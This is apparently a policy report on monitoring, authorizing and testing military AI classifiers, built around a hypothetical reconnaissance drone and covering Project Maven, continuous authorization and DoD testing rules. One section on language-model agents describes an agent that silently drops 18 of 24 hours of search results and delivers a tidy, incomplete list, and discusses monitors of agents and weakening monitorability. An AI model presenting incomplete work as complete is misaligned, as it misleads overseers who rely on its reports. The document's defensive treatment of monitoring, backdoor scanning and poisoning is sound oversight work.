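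Jamming can bias the results as well as delay them. Suppose that of every 1,000 vehicles the classifier labels, 800 are in a quiet area, where it is 95% accurate, and 200 are near the front, where it is 80% accurate. Overall accuracy is 92%. If the enemy jams the link near the front and those records never arrive, the analysts measure 95%. If accuracy near the front then falls to 50%, overall accuracy drops to 86%, but the analysts still measure 95%. The enemy can bias the results in the same way by shooting down drones. The unit should count missing records by area and treat a large number in any area as a warning that the results may be biased.

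The US Navy has built a way to monitor vehicles that are out of contact on most of their missions. These uncrewed underwater vehicles use sonar and trained models to hunt for mines, and radio barely penetrates seawater. Slides by Chen, a Navy captain, divide the system into the vehicle (the "wet edge"), a forward base (the "tactical edge") and a cloud, with tools for retraining and validating models and observing them on the vehicles. According to gCaptain, a maritime news site, sailors review the images, and the Navy can send new models to the vehicles when they surface. *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, by the software supplier Domino, reports that retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, but the project makes it plausible that a program can keep models current with only occasional contact. The Navy also has an advantage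 over the drone's analysts, because a suspicious object on the seabed usually stays there for a second look, while a pickup truck can drive away.

### Secrecy and confirmation

The truck's identity may come from a source more secret than the picture, such as an intercepted phone call. If an analyst attaches the identification to the picture, the whole record may have to move to a more restricted network that the developers cannot use. Passing back only the corrected label is safer, though even that could reveal the intercept. DoD tells programs to consider what their data reveals in combination and to involve data owners and classification authorities. For the drone, all three should agree on general rules before the first flight, because case-by-case rulings could easily take longer than the 30 days that each classifier flies.

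Often nobody can confirm what a vehicle was, because it left or a strike destroyed it along with the evidence. Analysts therefore need a third answer, "unknown", and the program has to report how often they use it. Suppose analysts examine 150 vehicles, identify 110, and find that the classifier got nine of those wrong, for an accuracy of 92%. Its accuracy on all 150 would be 94% if it was right about all 40 unknown vehicles and 67% if it was wrong about all of them. The actual figure is probably below 92%, because a truck half hidden under trees is hard for both the analyst and the classifier to identify.

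Analysts can also confirm a label too readily. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI targeting program. One officer in the book describes agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the drone's program counted such clicks as confirmed labels, it would be measuring agreement with the classifier, which could stay high while accuracy fell. Analysts who label for monitoring should see the picture without the classifier's answer.

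### Vehicles that nobody checks

A busy unit will be tempted to spend its five daily checks on vehicles that the classifier labels military, since those are the ones it might attack. Its analysts would never check the truck from 10:14. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this problem selective labels and illustrates it with lending. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can count its bad loans but can't tell how many of the people it rejected would have repaid.

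Suppose, as before, that the militia takes over 70 civilian pickups without changing how they look. The table shows what happens to every 1,000 vehicles on the road near the front.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles labeled military | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, actually military | 460 | 460 |
| Vehicles labeled civilian | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, actually military | 40 | 110 |
| Accuracy among vehicles labeled military | 92% | 92% |
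| Accuracy among all vehicles | 92% | 85% |

The number of missed military vehicles has nearly tripled, but analysts who check only the "military" labels see no change. Adding analysts would not help, because even checking all 500 of those labels would give 92%.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes the same problem in commercial software. When a company releases changes based on automated scores, without a trial, it stops measuring their real effects. The scores can then stop predicting real results while the remaining data looks the same. The paper's remedy is to run full trials on a random fraction of those changes.

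For the drone, analysts would check a random sample of the vehicles labeled civilian. In the example, the share of vehicles with that label that are actually military rises from 8% to 22%. With the error rates used earlier, analysts need to check about 33 vehicles to detect that rise, which takes 17 days at two a day. They can use the other three daily checks on vehicles labeled military, and weight the two groups by size when they estimate overall accuracy.

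*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes a related method for hospitals, where a model's alerts affect which patients' outcomes become known. The method adds randomness to the alerts, so that whether a case gets a label depends only on the model's prediction and a random number. A military unit could hardly withhold warnings from troops at random, but it can add random vehicles to the analysts' list without putting anyone at greater risk.

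*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows how a random sample of the items a filter excluded can put an upper limit on how many it missed. The limit is valid only if the team finalizes the filter before seeing the sample's labels and those labels are correct. If the drone's team lowers the threshold after studying the missed trucks, it needs a new sample to test the new setting. Random sampling also does not help when analysts cannot identify a vehicle in the sample.

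### What is publicly known about Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Special operators in Somalia, its first users, judged the software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus. They later found it helpful at times, and during one raid it spotted a person in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong. That figure covers only what the software flagged, so it does not measure how many people and vehicles the software missed.

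After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces. Manson told Jon Bateman, in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), that the early AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. This is the clearest public case of a military model failing in new conditions and being quickly repaired. The repair depended on plentiful images and working links to the companies, and a single night leaves little time for regression tests.

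According to press reports in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps' human analysts. That year, the corps' deputy commander gave the system a "C", AFCEA reported. Both assessments are now dated. By March 2026, Manson said, every combatant command had Maven, about 179 data feeds flowed into it, and US forces were using it in the war against Iran. Target recognition on board drones had gone less well. Algorithms adapted from Maven sometimes identified a Chinese destroyer, but the military struggled to install them on many kinds of drone.

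Outsiders appear to have no comparable accuracy figure for the current system. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. A source assured Manson that Maven's errors could be kept in check, but she told Burnett and Kelly (2026) of NPR that this "needs to be continually tested".

The volume of work makes it harder to check every target but easier to collect a large sample. GZERO Media (2026) reports, citing Manson, that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check them was eroding. If a careful check took five minutes, checking 5,000 targets would take 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts. Checking a random 5% would take 21 hours and yield 250 labels a day, 50 times as many as the drone's analysts collect. With a sample of that size, reviewers could detect a decline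 within days if they could establish what the targets were. The other 4,750 targets would still go unchecked, so the sampling would not protect people near them.

### Agents that act in many steps

Language-model agents carry out tasks by searching databases, running programs and sending messages, so monitoring them requires a different kind of record. The military is also adopting these agents, including a Pentagon "Agent Network" for battle management reported in an ExecutiveGov headline.

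Suppose the drone's unit asks an agent to list every truck that crossed a bridge in the past 24 hours. The agent's search of the picture archive stops after covering six hours, but the agent continues. It correctly matches the trucks it found to intelligence reports and produces a neat list that leaves out the other 18 hours. A reviewer who checked any one of the later steps would find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the original request with the search results.

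Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the whole task will be correct only about 82% of the time. To find out where a task failed, a reviewer needs the instructions and every action and result in order. Repeating the task may not help, because the archive will have changed. Reviewing one task could take an hour, so a unit that can confirm five vehicles a day may be able to review far fewer agent tasks.

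The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring should catch mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies, among other things. Of these, the vehicle classifier can only make mistakes, because it only labels pictures. An agent could also open a file it has no permission to use, or reach its goal in a way its operators would have forbidden.

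Developers now commonly have a second language model review an agent's actions and written reasoning (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). This method may become less dependable, because UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening in frontier models. A military program should therefore retest its monitor whenever it changes the agent. It could plant faults, such as a search that stops early, and count how many the monitor catches. It should also store the log where the agent cannot edit it and require a person's approval before the agent takes any irreversible step.

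### What to settle before fielding

Twelve days after the flight, an informant confirms that the militia was driving the truck from 10:14. The team must count the mistake against the classifier version used on that flight, even if a newer one has replaced it. If the mistake pushes that version's test past its limit, it sets off an alarm. Whether anyone acts on the alarm depends on decisions the program should have made before the first flight.

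One issue in collecting monitoring data is who controls the records. ExecutiveBiz reported that the Navy's mine-hunting project moved tools from five companies toward production. Each company could hold a different part of the records. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure and the lack of information sharing about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring. Companies can also leave a program or be sold. After Google left Maven, another firm maintained Google's algorithms for the program until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and the work stopped.

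The drone's contract should give the government its own copy of the pictures, outputs, version records and confirmed labels, in a format that another company can read. It should also let the government use them to test a competitor's model. A vendor may fairly keep some internal data private if detailed logs would expose its trade secrets, but it should not withhold the data the government needs to measure how often the model was wrong. Without these records, the government would also find it harder to replace a supplier that had stopped improving its product.

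Alerts must reach someone with the authority to act. If they go only to the contractor's developers, the unit may keep flying while the developers investigate. If they go only to the unit, other units with the same classifier may not hear of the problem. The program should send alerts to the mission owner, the program manager and every unit that uses the model. It should also limit how many alerts an enemy can cause. DoD warns that attackers can drive up the cost of monitoring, and a militia could do so by parking 200 plywood trucks along a road. Staff assigned to make a fixed number of random checks each day would continue to measure accuracy while others dealt with the decoys.

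The response should fit the cause, as in these illustrative rules for the drone.

| Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmed labels from an area for 14 days | Require a second source for every label there | Mission owner |
| Accuracy test raises an alarm | Stop using labels to choose targets until analysts find the cause | Mission owner |
| New version does worse than the old one on the same recent pictures | Reinstall the old version | Program manager |
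| Someone has altered the model file | Shut down the classifier and keep the camera running | Authorizing official |

Rolling back to an earlier version fixes a bad update, but it would not help with the pickups, because the old classifier would also label them civilian. Restricting the use of the labels is the better first response when conditions in the field have changed. Shutdown is fairly safe for the drone, since analysts can still watch the video. Shutting down a ship's missile defense system could be more dangerous than tolerating some errors, so its program would need another defense ready.

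DoD's lists of recommended controls include automated alerts, emergency shutoff and "fail in known state", meaning a system should stop in a condition its designers chose in advance. But a ground station cannot shut down a classifier it cannot reach, so the drone needs some rules on board. For example, it could mark every vehicle "unknown" after six hours without contact, or if most pictures look unlike the training data. The check on pictures would detect the snow, but it would miss the pickups.

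### Accepting that nobody will monitor a system

The exception to policy that lets an AI system operate without monitoring is available only "in certain use cases". DoD does not say which cases qualify or how long an exception may last.

An exception to monitoring can be justified. A drone that transmits monitoring data may reveal its position, and one that flies into its target is destroyed along with any records it has not transmitted. A unit with little bandwidth may need all of it to warn troops. Some tools, such as a model that sorts old training photographs, do so little harm when they fail that monitoring them is not worthwhile. A written exception requires someone to acknowledge that the system is not being monitored, whereas a program with a monitoring plan and a jammed link can appear to comply while collecting no data.

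However, monitoring is hardest near the enemy, where conditions also change fastest and mistakes do the most harm. The authorizing official is also poorly placed to judge the danger, because DoD does not hold authorizing officials responsible for model performance. Without a time limit, an exception that made sense for a two-week operation could last for years. If the drone labeled 1,000 vehicles a day and its accuracy fell unnoticed from 92% to 85%, it would make 2,100 more mistakes in 30 days.

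A unit that cannot monitor a system live can usually collect data another way. If it launches 200 one-way drones, it could fly ten recoverable ones with the same classifier over the same area and check their pictures. It could store records during radio silence and examine them afterward, or photograph captured vehicles to build a new test. An exception to monitoring is easiest to defend when the program has considered these substitutes and the mission owner has also signed it. The exception should state what failure could go unnoticed and for how long, and it should expire on a fixed date. The program also has to justify the exception in its plan of action, which already has a place for that date.

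## Obtaining a continuous authorization

A continuous authorization to operate (cATO) lets a development team release new versions of its software without an authorizing official's approval of each one. Officials approve the team, its procedures and the automated system that builds and tests its releases, and then monitor the results. This could suit the drone's program, which would otherwise need 36 decisions on retrained classifiers in three years. However, the Department of Defense designed the cATO for ordinary software, and the published requirements for a cATO concern security rather than accuracy.

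### From Kessel Run to the 2024 criteria

Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, received the first cATO on 18 April 2018, according to Rise8's *cATO Playbook* (2023). The authorizing official was Lauren Knausenberger, then the Air Force's director of cyberspace innovation. Kessel Run had automated its evidence, so it could produce a complete, current authorization package for every release in real time. Its first two applications under the cATO, Raven and Marauder, ran on the department's secret network. The unit borrowed from earlier government efforts to speed up ATOs, including an "ATO-in-a-day" scheme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

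Rise8, a company whose founder, Bryon Kroger, helped lead the Kessel Run effort and coined the term continuous authorization, complains that some later organizations gained the freedom to release software continuously without doing the security work. It calls this practice "Shadow ATO". Rise8 works in this field, so it is not a neutral source, but the Defense Department did set common requirements soon afterward.

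DoD set those requirements in a February 2022 memorandum, *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*, which reserves the final decision for the department's chief information security officer. An authorizing official who thinks a system qualifies takes the case to the security chief of the service or agency, and the two present it to the department. What they must present is detailed in DoD's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, which DoD dates to 29 May 2024 in its AI tailoring guide. In DevSecOps, developers, security staff and operators work together throughout and automate as many checks as they can.

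Practitioners disagree about what authorizing officials should approve. GovCIO's *DOD Accelerates Software Modernization with Agile DevSecOps Push* describes the department's goal as having these officials evaluate processes, platforms and people instead of individual products. Rise8 objects that federal law requires agencies to authorize systems, and that a capable team is no substitute for an authorized system. Under the 2022 memorandum, the system keeps its own ATO and the cATO changes only the requirements for renewing it, which largely answers the legal objection. The practical objection is harder to dismiss for AI because a careful team that follows the same training procedure every month can still produce a poor classifier by chance. Approving the procedure therefore does not establish that any particular version works.

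### What a team has to prove

A team can apply for a continuous authorization only if it already has an ATO with no findings of high or very high risk. Assessors then examine its platform, procedures and people for three abilities.

The first ability is continuous monitoring. The team must have a dashboard that shows the authorizing official the state of every security control, as close to real time as feasible, and must demonstrate it in operation. The team must submit a monitoring strategy with a timetable for checking the controls. For example, the drone's program might check the ground station's logs every minute and its door locks once a year. The team must also submit its limits on acceptable risk, a diagram of the data flowing across the authorization boundary, and the usual authorization package.

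Active cyber defense means responding to an attack while it is happening. DoD specifies that scanning for flaws and installing patches is not enough. The team must have an agreement with a certified cybersecurity service provider, which watches systems for intruders, and evidence that it has rehearsed its incident response. A qualified outside team must also run a penetration test on the development and operational environments within 90 days, and again every year. At the drone's pace, 12 new classifiers would enter service between annual tests.

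The remaining ability, secure automated development, depends on a pipeline, an automated sequence of steps that builds, tests and releases software each time developers submit a change. The team must follow one of the department's approved designs and produce a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, for everything that passes through the pipeline. It must also describe each control gate, a check that a release must pass to proceed, including what would stop a release and how staff would respond. Assessors expect to see every gate work, in a demonstration or at least in screenshots.

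Assessors also look at the staff. DoD asks for training records, proof that people have only the access their jobs require, and an active insider threat working group chaired by a senior leader. These requirements help protect AI systems because an insider with access to the training images could poison them. But none of the criteria covers the origin of training data or the accuracy of a model. DoD asks teams to measure how security events affect the mission, but those events don't include wrong labels.

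### How officials can withdraw it

A cATO has no end date and lasts as long as the team maintains the required security. If the service provider finds a problem, it investigates with the control assessor. Either can start a review if the problem exceeds the agreed limits, and the chief information security officer may then revoke the cATO. Grounds for revocation include weak security, an incident caused by poor practice, and a change in how much risk the department will tolerate. The system can go back to its original ATO if the previous authorizing official approves.

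Revoking the continuous authorization would therefore slow the drone's updates without stopping its flights, which makes it a more practical penalty than revoking the ATO and grounding the drone. DoD does not explain what happens if the original ATO's end date has passed in the meantime. The published grounds for revocation are only examples, so an official could in principle act on a fall in accuracy. However, the criteria do not require the team to set a threshold that would trigger a review.

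### How many systems have one

The department does not appear to have published a reliable count of continuous authorizations to operate (cATOs). DoD's *The State of DevSecOps* (2025) counts more than 50 software factories, which are teams with their own tools and processes for releasing software continuously, but a factory does not need a cATO to operate. DoD's *Software Modernization Implementation Plan FY25* lists piloting and issuing cATOs among the unfinished tasks from fiscal 2023 and 2024, and calls for statistics on how widely organizations have adopted cATOs.

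The clearest figure comes from the Army, whose chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said in April 2026 that it had four approved cATO platforms, one at a command and three in program offices (Federal News Network, *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026*, 2026). One platform can serve many products, so more than four systems probably benefit.

Reports that a system "uses" a cATO are weaker evidence. FedTech's *Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (2025) reports that in August 2024 Garciga named two Army programs using cATOs, the Nett Warrior battlefield-awareness system and the Gabriel Nimbus data platform. But the Army did not set its criteria for moving to cATOs until that December, in *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (Department of the Army, 2024). In 2025, George Lamb of the DoD CIO's office said that the Army had finally nominated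 three software factories after two years of struggle, and that his office was still evaluating them (GovCIO, *DOD Expands DevSecOps to Accelerate Software Deployment*, 2025). The programs named in 2024 may therefore have been working toward a cATO, or may have had only the Army's approval.

### A retrained classifier in the pipeline

Suppose the drone's developers work in a software factory with a cATO and have just finished collecting pictures for version 14 of the classifier. The table shows which of the factory's checks they can reuse and what they would have to add.

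| Stage | Usual software check | Addition for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A second person approves the change | Every picture has a recorded source and labeler |
| Build | The pipeline logs each step on protected computers | The log includes the dataset version and training settings |
| Scanning | Scanners look for known flaws and malicious code | Specialized tools look for backdoor triggers |
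| Testing | The program gives the expected results | The model stays within error limits on held-out pictures |
| Release | The team signs the file and can restore the old one | The old model returns with its own settings |
| Operation | The dashboard shows intrusions and missing patches | The dashboard also shows accuracy on confirmed labels |

At submission, an ordinary gate would check that the new pictures are valid image files. A data provenance gate would compare each picture's recorded source with a list of approved suppliers. If 200 of the 6,000 pictures came from a supplier that nobody had reviewed, this gate would stop the release. Someone would still have to inspect a sample of the pictures for false labels.

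The build stage also needs a different check. A team can often check ordinary software for tampering by building the same code on two separate computers and comparing the files. But two training runs on the same pictures can produce different models without any tampering. The team can instead fix the random choices in training where possible, record the settings, and compare how the two models label the same pictures. A large disagreement would need an explanation, but agreement would not rule out a backdoor whose trigger is missing from those pictures.

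Most software tests have one right answer, so a gate can require every test to pass. A classifier will always make some mistakes, so its gate needs a limit, such as the 95 mistakes per 1,000 held-out pictures in the program's change plan. An automated pipeline makes this limit easier to beat by luck, because trying again costs the developers almost nothing. A classifier with a true error rate of 11% would make 110 mistakes on average, but it has about a 7% chance of making 95 or fewer. If the developers submitted ten such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be

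1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%.

The pipeline should therefore log failed attempts, limit how many versions the developers can try on one set of pictures, and use a new set once they reach the limit.

A version that passes could go to two of the unit's 40 drones first. It could also run alongside version 13 for a few days, with operators seeing only version 13's labels while analysts check the cases where the two disagree. If version 14 turns out to be worse, the team has to restore the old settings along with the old model. Suppose version 14 takes larger images as input and uses a threshold of 0.47, while version 13 takes smaller ones and uses 0.5. A drone running the old model with the new settings could perform worse than it would with either complete version. The team can avoid this by packaging each model with its threshold and image-processing code.

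The authorizing official can approve the security gates, but the mission owner should set the performance limits. A version that passed every gate would then need no further signature. If a version failed a performance gate, the mission owner would decide whether to make an exception, rather than the developers, who have a deadline to meet.

### Instruction 8430.01

Parts of this approach became binding on 8 September 2026, when DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), Instruction 8430.01, took effect. The instruction covers software throughout its life, including software embedded in weapons. Research and early prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use.

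The services and agencies must run secure, automated pipelines and treat them as critical infrastructure. They must authorize, monitor and protect each pipeline according to the importance of its mission, because an intruder who controlled one could tamper with every product it releases. For factories in the department's shared catalogue, the minimum rating is moderate for both confidentiality and integrity. The drone's owner might rate integrity as high, so the program should check whether its factory exceeds the minimum.

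All software on the department's networks must also come with machine-readable evidence of its components, development, and security. The services and agencies must use continuous authorization strategies, although DoW does not define the term or list the 2022 memorandum among its references. Authorizing officials are to accept standard evidence from other organizations without repeating the assessment. In Carroll's drone-swarm case, the Army official who preferred different assessment methods would find it harder to justify a completely new package.

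Developmental testing finds faults while engineers can still fix them, and operational testing checks whether a system works for its users. The two must become one continuous series. Both kinds of testers can collect data at the same events but evaluate it separately. Operational testers must accept automated results and data from systems in service if they are realistic enough. Programs must still plan periodic, independent government security tests because automation supplies only part of the evidence. Rollback is also a required safeguard.

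The most important provision for the drone requires the services and agencies to identify the risks of each particular use of an AI-enabled capability, define measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment, and ensure that someone monitors them continuously in operation. This goes well beyond the tailoring guide, in which DoD expected the CDAO and system owners to set such thresholds later. But DoW sets no minimum accuracy, no minimum number of confirmed labels, and no penalty for missing a benchmark. A program could count checking five vehicles a day as continuous monitoring, and at that rate it would take more than three weeks to notice a seven-point fall in accuracy. The services and agencies can also request exceptions.

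### AI that writes software and AI in the field

The performance rule is in a part of the instruction titled "AI in Software Development", most of which concerns AI that writes code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) also described the instruction mainly in those terms. AI that writes code creates different risks from AI that operates on the drone. A language model that helps write the drone's radio software is used before the flight, and engineers can read and test the code it produces. The vehicle classifier produces a new classification for every vehicle the drone sees during the flight.

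The radio software's developers remain accountable for everything the language model wrote and must review and test it as rigorously as handwritten code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. The developers may use only approved AI tools whose makers followed the cybersecurity requirements in the tailoring guide. This last rule makes the guide's advice binding for coding tools, but the instruction contains no similar rule for a classifier in a weapon.

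The recordkeeping rule also fits the coding tool better than the drone's classifier. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Read literally, this covers the language model but not the pictures that trained the classifier. A program could argue for a broader reading, because the stated purpose is to make "AI-driven components" traceable, but the drone's team would be safer setting its own requirement to record training data. The benchmark rule does seem to cover the classifier, since it applies to capabilities "in operation", but a reluctant program could dispute this because the instruction does not define "AI-enabled capability".

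### Whether the AI criteria have appeared

In July 2025, DoD wrote in the tailoring guide that the CDAO and the CIO would establish criteria for AI systems to achieve a cATO. No such criteria appear to be public. In July 2026, the public library of the DoW CIO listed three documents on continuous authorization: the 2022 memorandum, the 2024 criteria and an implementation guide. The implementation guide groups its practices under platform, process and team, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD CIO Office Issues Guidance on DevSecOps Continuous Authorization to Operate*. Instruction 8430.01, issued two months later, does not list AI-specific cATO criteria among its references either. The department may have posted some on a restricted website.

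DoD's related plans for fiscal 2025 and 2026 were to find tools for tracking where data came from, write guidelines on tracing AI components, and run three pilots that would take models into production. DoD also promised a reference design for training, testing and deploying AI, but the library did not list one in July 2026, two months before the end of that period.

At a 2025 DevSecOps conference, Lamb said that for his office's purposes "AI is just software", GovCIO reported. That view is reasonable for a classifier's container and the libraries in it, but it is a poor basis for judging the model, because a team could meet every published cATO requirement without recording the source of any training image or testing the model on held-out data.

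### First approvals and hardware

A new program still needs a first ATO, because its team can apply for a cATO only after taking its platform through the RMF up to the monitoring step. A program can save time by joining a factory that already has a cATO, and this works best if the finished software also runs inside the factory's authorization boundary. DoD gives the example of Party Bus, a service of the Air Force's Platform One, where teams both develop and run their software.

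The drone fits a second arrangement, in which a factory sends software to a system with its own ATO. DoD's example is the Forge, a factory that supplies Navy ships. The factory and the ship have separate authorizations, so they need agreements on how software goes to the ship and how results come back. The drone's program would need similar agreements, and its developers could not release a classifier based on the factory's cATO alone.

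Security approval may not be the slowest step, either. DoD acknowledges that weapons programs need other certifications, including for safety and airworthiness, and that it has not modernized the processes for granting them. Lamb said that developers can change software for the F-35 fighter in an hour or two, but the change takes two years to reach production. A cATO would do little to shorten the part of that delay that security approval doesn't cause.

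The Army has had better results with at least one hardware project. Garciga told Federal News Network that the most successful of its four pipelines has "hardware in the middle". That pipeline's latest delivery took about a week instead of the usual 30 to 45 days, and its team now runs 23 development efforts at once, up from two. His account shows that a cATO can work for more than cloud software, but he did not identify the hardware, so it may have little in common with a drone that is often out of contact.

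A drone that is out of contact for six hours cannot update a dashboard, and an intrusion could go unnoticed until the drone lands. DoD asks for near-real-time monitoring only where feasible, so the official could accept records collected after each flight. Active cyber defense, however, would be largely impossible in the air.

The other problem is delivering updates. A 50-megabyte classifier takes 67 minutes to reach the base over a link of 100 kilobits a second. Crews can then copy it to the drones by cable, but drones at a distant outpost may keep running version 13 for days. Each drone should store the previous version so that a rollback needs only a short radio command. The pipeline must also track which version each drone is running, so that if officials withdraw version 14, they know which drones still have it.

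## Keeping evidence of reliability current over years of service

Suppose version 14 of the drone's classifier has passed every security gate, and all 40 drones have the new file. The unit still needs to know whether its crews can carry out their missions with it. Operational testing shows this, but each result applies only to the drone, its crews and the enemy as they were during the test. Over years of service, someone has to notice when a change invalidates an old result and arrange a new test.

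### Security approval and operational testing

An authorizing official asks whether the unit can accept the risk that an attacker will steal, alter or block the drone's data, while operational testers ask whether ordinary crews can do their job with the drone in realistic conditions. If the classifier wrongly labels 40 civilian vehicles in every 1,000 as military, a crew with 30 seconds for each picture might catch 30 of these mistakes, leaving 10. A crew with five seconds might catch only eight, leaving 32. The ATO is valid and the classifier is 92% accurate in both cases, so neither fact shows how many mistakes a crew will miss.

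The table adds the security review to the three kinds of weapons testing that appear in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

| Question | Who tests | Who oversees the work |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker steal, alter or block the data? | Control assessor | Authorizing official |
| Does the design work as intended? | Contractor and government developmental testers | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering |
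| Can real crews do the mission with it? | The service's operational test agency | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) |
| Will it survive an attack and damage its target? | Government live-fire testers | DOT&E |

The separation protects testers from pressure. A program manager who must deliver the drone on time has a reason to prefer clear weather and easy roads for the test, but an operational test agency does not answer to that manager. The disadvantage is that one office has to report problems to another. Testers who find that the classifier fails in forests cannot revoke the ATO, and the authorizing official, who can revoke it, is not responsible for the model's performance.

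### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets the rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the drone's classifier does.

Developers fit the model to a training set and adjust its settings with a validation set. They share a test set with the government's testers, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never see. It must share no examples with the other sets and must represent real operations. It should also include conditions absent from the training data and allow for faulty inputs.

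A program could follow the rule against using the same examples for training and testing and still have a poor test. If a drone circles a truck and takes 50 pictures, developers could train on 49 while the testers hold back one. No picture would appear in both sets, but the classifier would already have learned from that truck on that road in that light. The testers should therefore divide the pictures by vehicle, place and date.

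The independent set must also grow over time, which makes scores harder to compare. Suppose testers add 200 pictures of newly disguised trucks to the original 1,000, and the classifier gets 92% of the old pictures right but only 74% of the new ones. Its overall score falls to

(920 + 148) / 1,200 = 89%,

although the classifier has not changed. Testers can avoid confusion by reporting the scores for old and new pictures separately.

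The Department of Defense requires tests of the model inside the complete system, even if it scores well on pictures. Developers may compress the classifier to fit the drone's processor, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer digits, and testers must consider how this affects its answers. Operational testers must also examine how much work the system can handle, whether the crew can predict its behavior, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Live-fire tests must include data poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information from the model.

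Testing continues after the drone enters service. The program manager must write down the criteria that trigger a new operational test, and the test strategy must include a plan to spot changes in the design or environment that may require one. Test organizations must help the program detect drift promptly and support ways to return to an earlier version.

DoD doesn't specify how often to run these tests or how large a change requires one, only that testing must keep pace with the model's development. If a full test with crews took 10 days of flying, repeating it for each monthly classifier would take 120 days a year. A more practical plan would test every version on the withheld pictures and reserve the flights for larger changes, such as a new camera, a new mission or new enemy tactics. The pipeline's automated evidence could cover much of the routine testing, and DoD asks testers to automate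 as much as they can.

The testers also need information that a contractor may consider its own. Program managers must give them access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organizations are supposed to help write this access into contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarizes a GAO survey in which an Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

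The 2024 edition of the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It therefore does not cover the unit's document summarizer, and the program has to rely on the CDAO's testing guidance and its own tests. DoD promised to update the manual once test procedures for these models matured. Programs that use them should check the department's directives website for a later edition before assuming the exclusion still applies.

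### An assurance case for the classifier

By the time the drone enters service, the program will have a security assessment, an operational test report and probably a safety review. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose combining such documents in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. The team came from the CDAO's office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

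Their reason is that a system can pass every separate review and still be unsafe. In one example, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws in a robot, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group considers that a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously.

Every case starts from the same claim that the system, if used within the limits the team has set, will do its job at every stage of its life without creating unacceptable risk. In the preparation phase, the team divides this claim into smaller ones and decides what evidence each needs, who must accept that evidence and how to keep it current. The team then tests and improves the system until those people accept the case. After fielding, the team monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies a possible new risk.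 Existing test and security reports serve as evidence, so the method should not require a second set of tests.

Kapusta and colleagues do not set required performance levels, and they acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can apply the method. A small case for the drone might include the claim that version 14 labels at least 90% of vehicles correctly on the road near the front.

| Part of the case | Content | What makes it out of date |
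|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The militia does not use civilian pickups | A confirmed report that it does |
| Assumption | The camera and video settings match those in the test | A new lens or stronger compression |
| Evidence | Version 14 labeled 920 of 1,000 withheld pictures correctly | A new version of the classifier |
| Evidence | Random checks in service show no significant fall | Two weeks without confirmed labels |

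The claim is for 90% rather than 92% because the test result is only an estimate. With 95% confidence, the classifier's accuracy on pictures like these is at least

0.92 − 1.645√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 90.6%.

With only 150 pictures, the lower limit would be 88.4%, and the same score of 92% would not support the claim.

Suppose an informant confirms that the militia is driving a civilian pickup. One report is weak evidence of overall accuracy, and the analysts' random checks would take 23 days to detect a fall to 85%. But the report contradicts an assumption in the case, so the team can act the same day. The 920 correct labels are now out of date as evidence, because some test pictures show pickups labeled "civilian". The mission owner should stop relying on the claim and require a second source for every pickup while the testers relabel the pictures and repeat the test. The camera records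 are still valid, so nobody has to check them again.

### Whether assurance cases become paperwork

A team that writes a case to win approval has an incentive to look for supporting evidence. The drone's developers could cite the 920 correct labels and leave out a test in which the classifier correctly labeled only 65% of vehicles in the forest. Everything in their case would be true, but it would mislead a commander who sent the drone over a forest. By version 20, the developers might copy the previous case and change the numbers.

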